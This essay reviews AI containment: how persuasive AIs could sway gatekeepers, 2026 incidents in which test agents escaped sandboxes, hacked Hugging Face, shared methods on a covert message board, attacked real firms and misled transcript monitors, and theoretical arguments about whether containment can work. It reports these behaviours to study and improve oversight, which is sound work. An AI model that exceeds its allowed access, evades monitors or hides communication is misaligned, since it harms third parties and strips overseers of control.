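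Direct evidence about decisions that weaken human control is scarce. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) reports eight researchers' estimates of how much an AI's persuasion would raise the chance of such a decision, and the estimates differed sharply.

### Precautions for the people involved

Keepers can avoid open conversation by restricting the AI to a few fixed answers, but this makes it much less useful. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest a milder restriction on the length and speed of its messages. This would remove the AI's advantage over skilled human persuaders, but the slowed AI still moved opinions by nearly ten points. Babcock and colleagues suggest adding noise to the AI's output to destroy hidden messages, which does not stop it from persuading the gatekeeper with arguments they can read.

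Screening is feasible for such a small staff, but it is hard to know what to screen for. Confidence is a poor guide, since Yudkowsky's first two opponents were confident they would not let the AI out and then did. Age, politics and personality may not help much either. Hackenburg and colleagues divided their participants into 49 overlapping subgroups, and the AI had a statistically clear lead over human persuaders in 45 of them. Knowledge of the topic helped a little, as the AI's lead was 7.0 points among less informed people and 5.4 among better informed ones.

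The studies of misleading AIs suggest that staff could train with drills in which an AI deceives them and an instructor then explains how, since people grow more cautious after they discover that an AI is unreliable. An AI that gives accurate advice until the one occasion that matters would provide no such lesson. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments, so it may also help to have someone else check the AI's claims with the gatekeeper before anyone acts on them. That person must be able to recognize the errors, which becomes less likely as the AI gets cleverer.

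Preventing accidental release requires training more people than just those who talk to the AI. Babcock and colleagues propose identifying actions whose danger is not obvious and warning everyone who works near the AI about them. They noted in 2017 that nobody had yet studied how an AI might get people to open a container by accident. The rules of the AI-box game exclude this case.

A fixed, partly automated procedure can separate talking to the AI from the power to release it. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a discussion on a role-playing game's forum, Byzantine Laser suggests giving control of outside connections to people who have little or no contact with the AI. Another participant compares this with prison psychologists, who talk to inmates but don't carry the keys. A computer could also enforce a delay. For example, a request to open the container could take effect only after 30 days,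 during which anyone on the staff could cancel it. A gatekeeper who changed their mind, as Tuxedage's opponent did, would then have time to act. The delay doesn't protect against a trick, however, because a person who doesn't know they are opening the container won't file a request.

The keepers could censor alarm reports to protect investigators from the AI's own words, perhaps giving only the time, the barrier involved and a code for the type of event. But investigators need details to repair the barrier and to tell real alarms from false ones. The keepers could let a specialist with no power over the container read the full record, though that person might still pass on the AI's message in good faith.

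### Whether several gatekeepers fail independently

Guillotine requires five of seven administrators to agree before the isolation can be loosened, and Levy and colleagues also recommend requiring several people to authorize sensitive steps. A participant in Byzantine Laser's discussion compares this to prisons. Many inmates presumably argue for their release, but few get out that way, because they would have to convince a whole system of guards and rules. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because prisoners are not vastly more intelligent than their guards, and guards do not depend on them for scientific advice.

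Additional gatekeepers help only if all of them must agree to open the container. Suppose that each of three gatekeepers has a 10% chance of giving way, independently of the others. If any one of them can open the container alone, the chance that it will be opened is about 27%. If all three must act together, the chance falls to 0.1%.

It is doubtful that gatekeepers would give way independently of one another. Suppose one in ten of the AI's arguments is very strong and convinces each gatekeeper 82% of the time, while the others convince each gatekeeper only 2% of the time. A single gatekeeper still gives way 10% of the time on average, but a group offers much less protection than it would if its members decided independently.

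| Gatekeepers who must all agree | Chance of release if they fail independently | Chance of release if some arguments are strong for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.7% |

With three gatekeepers, the risk is 55 times as high as it would be if they were independent, and adding two more reduces it by only about a third.

The AI's lead in nearly every subgroup suggests that real committees of varied ages and political views could still share a weakness, as in the last column. But those figures are averages for separate groups, and they do not show whether the same argument would persuade every member of a committee. To find out, researchers would have to present the same argument to many committees and count how often all the members gave way. Yudkowsky suggested committee versions of his game in 2002, but the repetitions described above all used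 a single gatekeeper.

Members of a committee also influence one another. An AI that convinces one of them gains an advocate whom the others know and trust. Having members vote before any discussion would reduce this effect, as would showing some members only test results, not the AI's own words. But somebody still has to choose and summarize those results, and if the AI has misled that person, every member will vote on the same mistaken summary.

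## How containers fail when they are built and used

A well-designed container can still leak, without anyone intending it, if people build or run it badly, for example by entering a wrong setting or dismissing an alarm. Improving the design does not help a laboratory that failed to follow the old one. Design flaws are different because they cause leaks even when people follow the design exactly. An air gap, for instance, lets persuasive text out however well engineers maintain it.

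Some failures fall between the two. Designers may leave a channel open for convenience, assuming it will carry only what they intend. The finished container then matches its plans, but the plans depend on an assumption that nobody has properly checked.

In the summer of 2026, several organizations disclosed that AI models had attacked outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had turned off safeguards that stop released models from hacking to measure the models' full abilities, so they were relying mainly on the test environment to keep the models away from real targets.

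### OpenAI's package service

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each agent worked in an isolated environment with no direct internet access. Agents could still install software through a package service, a program on OpenAI's network that downloaded it from the internet for them. OpenAI did not intend agents working on different tasks to communicate.

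The container was safe only if the package service did nothing except supply packages. Starting on July 8, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to reach the internet. They then used exposed credentials and further flaws to enter the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

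Under Lampson's transitivity rule, the package service had to be either trusted or confined. It was not confined, because it could reach the internet, and OpenAI trusted it more than its code warranted. The service was also what Lampson called a storage channel, because agents could write to it as well as read from it. From May 12, agents left notes there for one another, and the notes became a message board for sharing methods and passwords.

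Like the Super Mario AGI, the agents left their environment to get a higher score, in their case by looking for answers to their test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of them already had the answer their task required but believed the grader would also check how they had found it. The grader made no such check, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

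Impossible tasks seem to have contributed. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that the company's own monitoring had caught the intrusion. Hugging Face had informed law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, OpenAI came forward on July 21 and said that its security team had discovered the unusual activity and that Hugging Face had detected and stopped it. OpenAI's August reports describe a longer series of warnings.

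| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| June 27 | An alarm led responders to the test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the package service | OpenAI closed the known routes and restarted the tests on July 7 |
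| July 19 | An alarm reported unusual use of credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

News reports differ on how long OpenAI took to realize its models were responsible. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* says it took at least a week, while The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) says that staff "didn't notice for weeks". The length depends on where the count begins, since OpenAI made the connection 12 days after the agents got back onto the internet in July, but 69 days after the first note. The Post's wording is also not quite accurate, because the June alarm worked and somebody investigated it, although the responders misjudged what they found.

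METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organizations, reviewed the agents' behavior. But OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). None of the four dates in the table falls in that period, so the evidence about missed warnings comes mainly from OpenAI.

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, a kind of semantic tripwire, but did not run them on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because during the investigation OpenAI made the monitors better at recognizing this behavior.

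After the breach, OpenAI removed the package service from its research sandboxes and at first blocked all their outgoing connections. It locked away the research model's weights and stopped training it. High-risk code must now run behind two separate layers of network isolation, and the reasoning monitors must cover all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If a severe alarm sounds, responders must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

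OpenAI also paused part of the training of its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI describes "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Babcock and colleagues expected developers to avoid strong containment because it slows research, but in this case the failure of a light container also slowed research.

### A simulation with a real internet connection

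OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents on July 30, and the company later found a fourth. All four happened in tests built by Irregular, an outside partner. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

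- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task.
- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

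The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything. Anthropic had not noticed either, partly because it generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterward. The first three incidents involved six runs. If reviewers had read a random 1% of the 141,006 transcripts, they would have had about a 94% chance of missing all six.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had reason to think their targets were simulated. In its fuller assessment in September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their statements. It now faulted the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing and for being willing to risk harm to complete a task.

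Part of the evidence came from restarting Mythos 5 partway through its run and adding signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still believes none of the incidents would have occurred if the isolation had worked as intended. That is compatible with the models having faults, because the open connection gave them an opportunity and the faults affected how they used it.

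The incidents also complicate the case for nested simulations, which assumes that an AI will behave well if it doubts that its world is real. Mythos 5 instead used the possibility that it was in a simulation to justify an attack. An AI in a hacking exercise is told to attack, so if it thinks it is in a simulation, it has no reason to fear a penalty for attacking.

Anthropic then checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behavior, but monitors that read transcripts afterward missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. So an argument that misleads a human reader can also mislead a semantic tripwire. A technical tripwire that stopped the run at any connection to an outside address would not have needed to evaluate the argument.

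### Similar failures elsewhere

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave agents internet access so they could download tools, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer.

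The maintainer refused. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behavior began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. No agent broke out of the sandbox. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit this judgment quickly enough as models improved.

The AZB's *AI Safety Fears Grow as Rogue Models Test the Limits of Control* reports that Meta disclosed that a configuration error in an outside test had given one of its models unintended internet access. An earlier warning came in April, when an Anthropic researcher received an email from an unreleased Mythos model saying it had escaped its sandbox, according to Hindustan Times' *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet*. That model did not go on to attack other companies.

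### What would have prevented each failure

Measured against the six requirements in *The AGI Containment Problem*, the containers lacked different things.

| Case | Requirement that was missing | Would physical disconnection have prevented it? | Would a narrower channel have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocking unintended input and output, isolating tests from one another, and reliable shutdown | Yes for the intrusion, but not for notes between agents that still shared a service | Probably, if agents could only read from a fixed collection of packages |
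| Anthropic | Blocking unintended input and output | Yes | Yes, if the machines could reach only the model and the practice target |
| AISI | Reliable checks that stop a run | Yes, but agents could not have downloaded tools during the test | Largely, if agents could download from approved sites but not post or send messages |
| Meta | Blocking unintended input and output | Yes | Probably, if it allowed only the connections the test needed |

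Physical disconnection would have been harder to arrange than the table suggests. An agent's actions run in the sandbox, but the model that chooses them usually runs on other computers. The testers would have to put those computers behind the same air gap or leave one link open. They would also have to copy in all the software beforehand, and an agent that needed something they had not foreseen would fail for reasons unrelated to its ability.

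An air gap has to exist in practice as well as on paper. Both Anthropic and Irregular believed that the machines had no internet access, so writing "disconnected" into the plan would have changed nothing unless somebody checked. It is easier to check that a cable is missing than to check a list of network rules.

Limiting the AI to a few bits of output would not have suited these tests. A yes/no answer can show whether a model knows about a software flaw, but not whether it can exploit the flaw over many hours of work.

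### Whether stronger containers would fail in the same way

These failures may be weak evidence about strong containment. The test environments were light containers, and in the cases from three of the four organizations, the internet was already open, so the models could reach it without breaking through anything. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has audited systems used in nuclear plants, as calling sandboxes "notoriously insecure". She also said that OpenAI's environment was never truly sealed, because the agents could use the package service. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect such systems from outside networks, and no model in these cases crossed a physical gap.

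The opposite view is that real containers fail because of setup errors, and that more capable systems will find more of these errors. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had broken out of sandboxes before, and that the company always tries to patch the sandboxes but nobody can patch everything a creative AI might do. Events in early July support this view. After OpenAI found that agents had taken over the package service, it repaired the service and restarted the tests, but the agents were back on the internet a day later. A setting that was harmless when no model could exploit it can become a way out as models improve, even if nobody changes the container.

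Khlaaf's argument seems right about the barriers but is less reassuring about the people, because a team that dismisses an alarm or misunderstands its partner could do the same with a much stronger container. Heavy containment also gives its builders more to set up correctly, although several independent barriers should make any one mistake less serious.

The cases cannot settle the disagreement because none of them involved a superintelligence or tested heavy containment such as fully encrypted computation. They are also a poor guide to how often containers fail, since an organization that never searched its transcripts would have nothing to disclose.

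### Changes and proposals since

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defense. It paused its cybersecurity tests and some training, then set rules for itself and for outside testers of models with reduced safeguards:

- Tests run without internet access by default, and testers check the isolation before each one.
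- The model first tries to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.
- Testers confirm that each task has a solution.
- Prompts state what the model may and may not do, for example "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access."
- A monitor watches each run and ends it if the model exceeds its limits.

The rule about prompts corrects the mistake of telling models something false about their environment. The false statement gave the models a reason to doubt what they saw, whereas an instruction still applies if the isolation fails. But an instruction protects only against a model that obeys it, so the other checks are still needed. Those checks take time, but some testers say they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

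Other proposals would rely less on the companies' judgment. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic is broader than the review OpenAI commissioned, since it covers transcripts outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. Disclosure laws in California and New York apply only if an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, so OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the breach, according to Booth. Gabe Weil of the Institute for Law and AI proposes strict liability, under which a developer would pay for any harm its AI caused, even if nobody intended it. Hindustan Times' *Should AI labs be treated like the owners of dangerous animals?* compares this with the rules for keeping wild animals. Strict liability would give companies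 a reason to look for setup errors before a test, though money paid afterward could not undo an irreversible escape.

Some people compare AI test sites with biological containment laboratories. The virologist Angela Rasmussen does so satirically in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* (2026), pointing out that institutions and several levels of government regulate work with viruses. She does not propose rules for AI, but similar regulation would presumably mean outside inspections and stricter precautions for more dangerous models. Biologists often know a good deal about an organism before they choose precautions for it, whereas AI testers are still trying to find out how dangerous a new model is. The testers would have to start with strict containment and relax it as results came in.

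## The arguments that every container leaks

Better engineering could have prevented most of the container failures of 2026, but some critics argue that a superintelligence's container would leak however well people built and ran it. Chalmers, for example, argues that a leakproof world is impossible or pointless. Other arguments rest on the limits of the designers' imagination, the mathematics of computation, and what a container's owners stand to gain by opening it.

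Critics who call containment impossible may mean that there is a mathematical proof of impossibility, given certain axioms, or they may mean "I can't see any way to do that." *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes this distinction from Yudkowsky. The argument from computation offers a proof, while the argument from imagination is a judgment, though people often state it just as firmly.

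### Channels nobody has thought of

The argument from imagination has four premises:

1. A container holds only if it leaves the AI no usable channel to the outside.
2. Its designers can close only the channels they have thought of.
3. A superintelligence can think of channels that its designers have missed.
4. An AI that wants to get out will look for them.

If all four are true, the AI seems bound to get out sooner or later.

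The history of codes and ciphers supports the second premise. In his post *Schneier's Law*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier observes that anyone, even a clueless amateur, can create a cipher that they cannot break themselves. People then treat their failure to break it as evidence that nobody can. A reader of the post quoted an example from Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP. As a student in the early 1970s, Zimmermann invented a scheme he thought was brilliant. Years later he found it in introductory textbooks as a simple homework exercise in codebreaking.

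Schneier's remedy is to have the best cryptographers attack a cipher for years. That helps less if the eventual attacker will be better than all of them. Suppose engineers think there is a 50% chance that their container has no flaw, a 40% chance that it has one people could find, and a 10% chance that it has one only a superintelligence could find. Human experts then search thoroughly enough to find any flaw people could find, and they find none. The chance of a flaw falls from 50% to about 17%, and further human review cannot lower it. The weaknesses that AI models found in widely used cryptography in 2026 suggest that experts can miss such flaws for a long time.

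In *Security in the Real World*, Schneier distinguishes safety engineering, which guards against random faults, from security engineering, which guards against an adversary who repeatedly makes exactly the wrong thing fail at exactly the wrong time. He calls the latter "programming Satan's computer" because the engineer has to assume that the adversary is inside the machine, as a hostile AI in a container would be.

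The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He was answering the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge asks readers to imagine being a prisoner in a house with limited access to outside data. The prisoner's masters think a million times more slowly, so ten years for the prisoner would be about five minutes for them. Vinge has little doubt that, over a period of years, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

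Vinge regards speed as the weaker kind of superintelligence. He doubts that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of its own time, would reach any human insight. A mind that was better in kind, not just faster, would presumably be harder to hold than his prisoner.

His example is persuasive, but it doesn't involve an unknown channel. The prisoner escapes through advice that its masters have chosen to read, so the example mainly supports Chalmers's point about observation. Speed also gives the prisoner more time to prepare an elaborate plan, but no more evidence about how its masters will react. If they reply once a day, it waits about 2,700 years of its own time for each reply.

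### Barriers that do not have to outwit anyone

Some barriers work even against channels that nobody has listed. A thick wall muffles sound whatever message it carries, and a processor without power cannot compute anything. Intelligence helps a system find a way out if there is one, but some containers may not have one. A genius locked in a bank vault without tools is no better than anyone else at getting through the steel.

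Physics and mathematics also limit what any machine can do. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* argues that no machine, however intelligent, can break the laws of physics or compute a function that an ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory could not. Information theory limits how much a machine can communicate through a noisy channel. If noise restricts a channel to one bit an hour, even a superintelligence cannot reliably send more than 24 bits a day through it. Keepers can therefore cap a channel's capacity by adding noise, without knowing how the AI would use the channel.

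This reply exposes a gap in the argument. The premises show that designers cannot be certain their list of channels is complete, but not that it is incomplete. A container with few parts, each doing a simple job, may have no usable channel left to discover, however intelligent the AI is.

The reply is also limited because a machine is bound by the actual laws of physics, which people may not fully know. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* itself cites an oddity in Mercury's orbit that showed Newton's physics needed revision. An AI confined to a processor would have few ways to experiment with unknown physics, so this kind of escape seems unlikely, but nobody can calculate how unlikely.

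Real containers also need power cables, cooling, doors and repairs, which make them more complicated than a simple wall. And a wall can't protect against an answer that the keepers themselves take outside. Inert barriers are therefore a good reply to the claim that a superintelligence could always break out by its own efforts, but not to the claim that it could persuade somebody to let it out.

### A perfect harm-checker

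*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) bases its argument on the halting problem, the problem of finding a procedure that determines whether any given program, run on any given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved that no such procedure exists. If it did, somebody could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts.

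Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a perfect harm-checker, called Harm. It takes a program *R* and its input *D*, always finishes, and always says correctly whether running *R* on *D* would harm people. They show that Harm cannot exist:

1. Assume that Harm exists.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation. If that computation ever stops, HaltHarm does something known to harm people.
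4. The isolated computation harms nobody, so HaltHarm is harmful exactly when *T* stops on *I*.
5. Ask Harm whether HaltHarm is harmful. Its answer also reveals whether *T* stops on *I*.
6. Since this works for every *T* and *I*, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So Harm does not exist.

For example, *T* might search the whole numbers for a counterexample to some unproved conjecture and stop only if it finds one. To determine whether the combined program is harmful, Harm would have to settle the conjecture. A checker might settle one conjecture, but the proof shows that no checker can determine whether the combined program is harmful for every possible *T*.

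Alfonseca and colleagues apply this theorem to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence can run any program on any input, and that at least one of the things it can do harms people. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of predicting what a program will do with *busy beavers*. These are simple abstract computers that start with a blank tape, write as many symbols as possible for a machine of their size, and then stop. The best machine found with five internal states wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps. About 40 other five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. If machines this small are so hard to predict, they reason, a superintelligence must be harder.

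The example has since become less discouraging. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every five-state machine with a computer-checked proof. It did so by working through particular machines, although the general problem remains unsolvable.

### What the theorem leaves open

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, relies on that difference between all programs and particular ones. It gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops, which is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras's theorem.

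Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply, which is why they assume that a superintelligence can run any program. CSER answers that engineers could build one that does not run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary. This is reasonable in principle, but much of the usefulness of today's AI agents comes from writing and running new programs, and a system that could run only approved ones would lose some of that usefulness. CSER also concedes that a program whose consequences people could predict in principle may be too complex for them to predict in practice.

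The theorem also permits a checker whose only mistakes are refusals of harmless programs. Harm has to approve every harmless program and refuse every harmful one, but a more cautious checker could refuse any program that it cannot prove harmless within, say, an hour.

| Checker | Does it approve harmful programs? | Does it refuse harmless programs? | Can it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right about every program | Never | Never | No |
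| Refuses everything | Never | Always | Yes |
| Approves only what it can prove harmless in time | Never, if its definition of harm is right | Sometimes | Yes |
| Refuses only what it can prove harmful in time | Sometimes | Never, if its definition of harm is right | Yes |

Programmers already use cautious checkers. The Rust compiler, for instance, rejects some correct programs because it cannot verify that they handle memory safely.

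The deadline also answers an objection from Iyad Rahwan, who co-wrote the paper. He says in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that people might be unable to tell whether a checker was still analyzing a threat or had stopped to contain it, which would make the checker unusable. With a deadline, they would know within the hour. Alfonseca and colleagues write that the best anyone can achieve in practice is a small but positive error rate. If so, all the errors could still be refusals of harmless programs.

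A cautious checker is useful only if it approves something worth running. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, whereas people want a superintelligence to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. Even the proofs that Claude wrote in 2026 mostly rule out crashes. Nobody has written a definition of harm to people that a program could check. The lack of one seems a more serious obstacle than the halting problem, because even a checker for very simple programs would need such a definition.

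The theorem is also about whether harm can be predicted, not whether an AI can get through a barrier. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Sealing the machine up for good would not meet this definition, because it would block harmless actions too. They also suppose, for the sake of argument, that people already have an environment that holds the AI perfectly, and ask whether experts could test the AI there and be sure it was safe to release. The theorem therefore applies to the decision to release an AI or one of its answers.

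*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) describes containment as impossible in principle. The published paper makes the narrower claim that "total containment" is impossible in principle.

The same reply applies to later arguments of this type. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses the theorems of Turing and the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. But something unpredictable can still be contained. For example, nobody can predict which ball a lottery machine will draw, but the balls stay in the drum until someone opens it.

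Alfonseca and colleagues also appeal to Rice's theorem, which rules out a general test for any property of what a program computes, unless every program has the property or none does. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, by Matthew Fox, objects that containment depends on how a program computes as well as on its results. For example, two programs might always give the same answers, but one first writes a secret in the computer's memory and then erases it. Anyone who can watch the memory learns the secret from that program only. Rice's theorem does not cover a property that can differ between two such programs, so it does not settle whether a general test for containment is possible.

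Fox still suspects that no such test exists, citing Yudkowsky's success in talking his way out in the AI-box games. But those games tested people, so they have little bearing on what an algorithm can decide.

### Programs that are bound to stop

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no verifier can judge every possible AI, and propose building only AIs that are certain to stop. A basic neural network is already certain to stop, because it performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, on each input. If the input has *L* bits, there are 2 to the power *L* possible inputs, and a verifier can in principle run the network on every one and check each output.

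In practice, the number of possible inputs grows far too fast to check them all. Melo and colleagues mention 2⁸⁰ as an example of a tractable limit. A billion computers, each checking a billion inputs a second, would need about two weeks to check that many. But 80 bits is only ten characters of text at the usual eight bits each. A page of 2,000 characters has 16,000 bits, and the number of possible pages has more than 4,800 digits.

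An easier method is to check each output with a second program, the judge, which replaces any output it rejects with a harmless default. If the network and the judge both always stop, no rejected output can get out. The method filters what leaves the container, so its value depends on the judge. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining what the judge should accept is the main practical difficulty.

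AI agents cause a further problem because they run in loops. A language model may produce each piece of text in a limited number of steps, but a program can keep calling it until some task is finished, which may never happen. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole agent to stop after a set number of steps. Another option is to give the agent a score of

*U*(*t*, *s*) = *R*(*s*) − *C*(*t*),

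where *R*(*s*) is the reward for reaching state *s* and *C*(*t*) is a cost that keeps rising with time *t*. Past some point the cost exceeds any possible reward, so an agent that really maximizes this score has a reason to stop. The counter seems safer for containment, since it doesn't depend on what the agent wants.

Melo and colleagues argue that it is little help that real computers have limited memory, and so are never strictly subject to the halting problem, because checking a computer fully would take a much larger computer, which would itself need checking. Even a tiny memory of one million bits has 2^1,000,000 possible states.

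They also concede that guaranteeing an AI will stop makes its behavior possible to check but doesn't ensure that the behavior is good. An AI could stop within a second, after printing a sentence that leads its readers into a disaster years later. To foresee that, the judge would have to predict the readers as well as the program, and a limit on the AI's running time doesn't limit how long the readers can act on what they read.

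### Owners who open the container

Even a flawless container protects people only while its owner keeps it closed. The argument from incentives is that owners will not do so for long:

1. An AI earns more for its owner when it has more freedom to act.
2. The owner can decide to give it more freedom.
3. An owner who refuses will lose ground to rivals who agree, or who never built a container.

Vinge thinks that building rules into an AI's mind strict enough to make it safe would also make it clearly less able than versions without them, so competition would favor the more dangerous versions. He expects laws to fail too, because a country that forbids an advance in automation only ensures that somebody else gets it first.

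Owners may also gain from opening a container even when society as a whole would lose. Suppose a company worth $500 billion could earn $20 billion by connecting its AI to the internet, with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, five times the gain. But the company cannot lose more than the $500 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is $5 billion. Opening the container therefore looks profitable to the company. Strict liability would not change this, because no court can collect more than the company has.

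The usual reply is that an owner's ability to release the AI calls for rules but is not a flaw in the container's design. A bank vault is not defective just because its owner can leave the door open. By Yampolskiy's definition, an AI has not escaped if its owner approved its connection to the internet. Someone other than the owner may therefore need to control the AI's release, such as a regulator whose consent the owner must obtain first, but the argument does not show that containers leak.

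Designers bear somewhat more responsibility than this reply implies. A container that makes an AI ten times slower gives its owner a stronger reason to open it than one that makes it 10% slower, and that difference depends on the design. Babcock and colleagues made usability one of their criteria for this reason. Designers can reduce what an owner gives up by keeping the container closed, even though they can't control what their rivals do.

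A law can be useful without stopping every developer, so Vinge's view of laws seems too sweeping. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of opening their containers, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. With three developers, it is about 14%. A law that reduced the number of organizations able to build such an AI would therefore help, even if it made none of the remaining ones more careful. Competition makes the real situation worse than in this example, because one developer's decision to open its container puts pressure on the others to open theirs.

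### What the designers themselves conclude

People who design containers are rarely confident in them. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom describe their review of ways to control an Oracle as a "generally discouraging exercise". Armstrong's companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, says that Oracles are "not particularly safe", since people might fall into traps, give in to manipulation or become dependent on the answers. But it calls them "strictly safer" than AIs that can act freely.

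An Oracle is presumably called "strictly safer" because a free AI could send people the same messages and do many other things. That is right if people treat the two the same way. But they may trust advice more because it comes from a sealed machine, or build a more powerful AI because they think they can contain it, and either response could add to the risk.

Yampolskiy has become more pessimistic. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, he hoped that his protocol "might delay" the harmful effects of superintelligence while people enjoyed its benefits. Alfonseca and colleagues quote the same paper's advice that keepers should never let an AI out of its box. If confinement only delays an escape, keepers probably can't follow this advice indefinitely unless they use the delay to find a better solution or shut the AI down. By 2020, Yampolskiy had concluded that people can hope for "Safer AI" at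 most, not completely safe AI.

He also argues that there is no such thing as partial safety where humanity's existence is at stake. This is a fair warning against complacency, because a 5% chance of extinction would be intolerable. But a measure that reduces the chance from 10% to 5% still prevents half the expected loss. On that view, a container can be well worth having even if nobody should feel safe behind it. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* appears to share this view.

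Babcock and colleagues see containment as a tool for testing, and in their 2017 guidelines they promise only a "certain level of safety" while researchers study an AI. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom similarly treats limits on an AI's capabilities as a temporary supplement to giving it good motives. Yampolskiy, citing that book, says researchers generally agree that such limits are temporary at best. The designers therefore agree with the critics more than you might expect from the title *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*.

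### If the confined system can suffer

A container that worked perfectly could still wrong the AI inside it. Chalmers worries about switching off a simulated world with conscious inhabitants, and the same worry extends to other designs. Ord's Oracle loses its memory after every answer, the keepers in Christiano's design destroy the AI before they read its reply, and the agents in Cannell's simulations live through hardship so observers can see how they behave.

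In Vinge's example, a mind thinks a million times faster than its keepers, so two weeks of their time would feel to it like about 38,000 years of confinement, if it feels anything at all. Vinge also recalls a principle from the mathematician I. J. Good, one of the first to write about machines cleverer than people, that people should treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. This would give keepers who hope that a superintelligence will one day be considerate toward them a reason to be considerate toward the AIs they confine, though Vinge admits that it is hard to say what they would gain by it.

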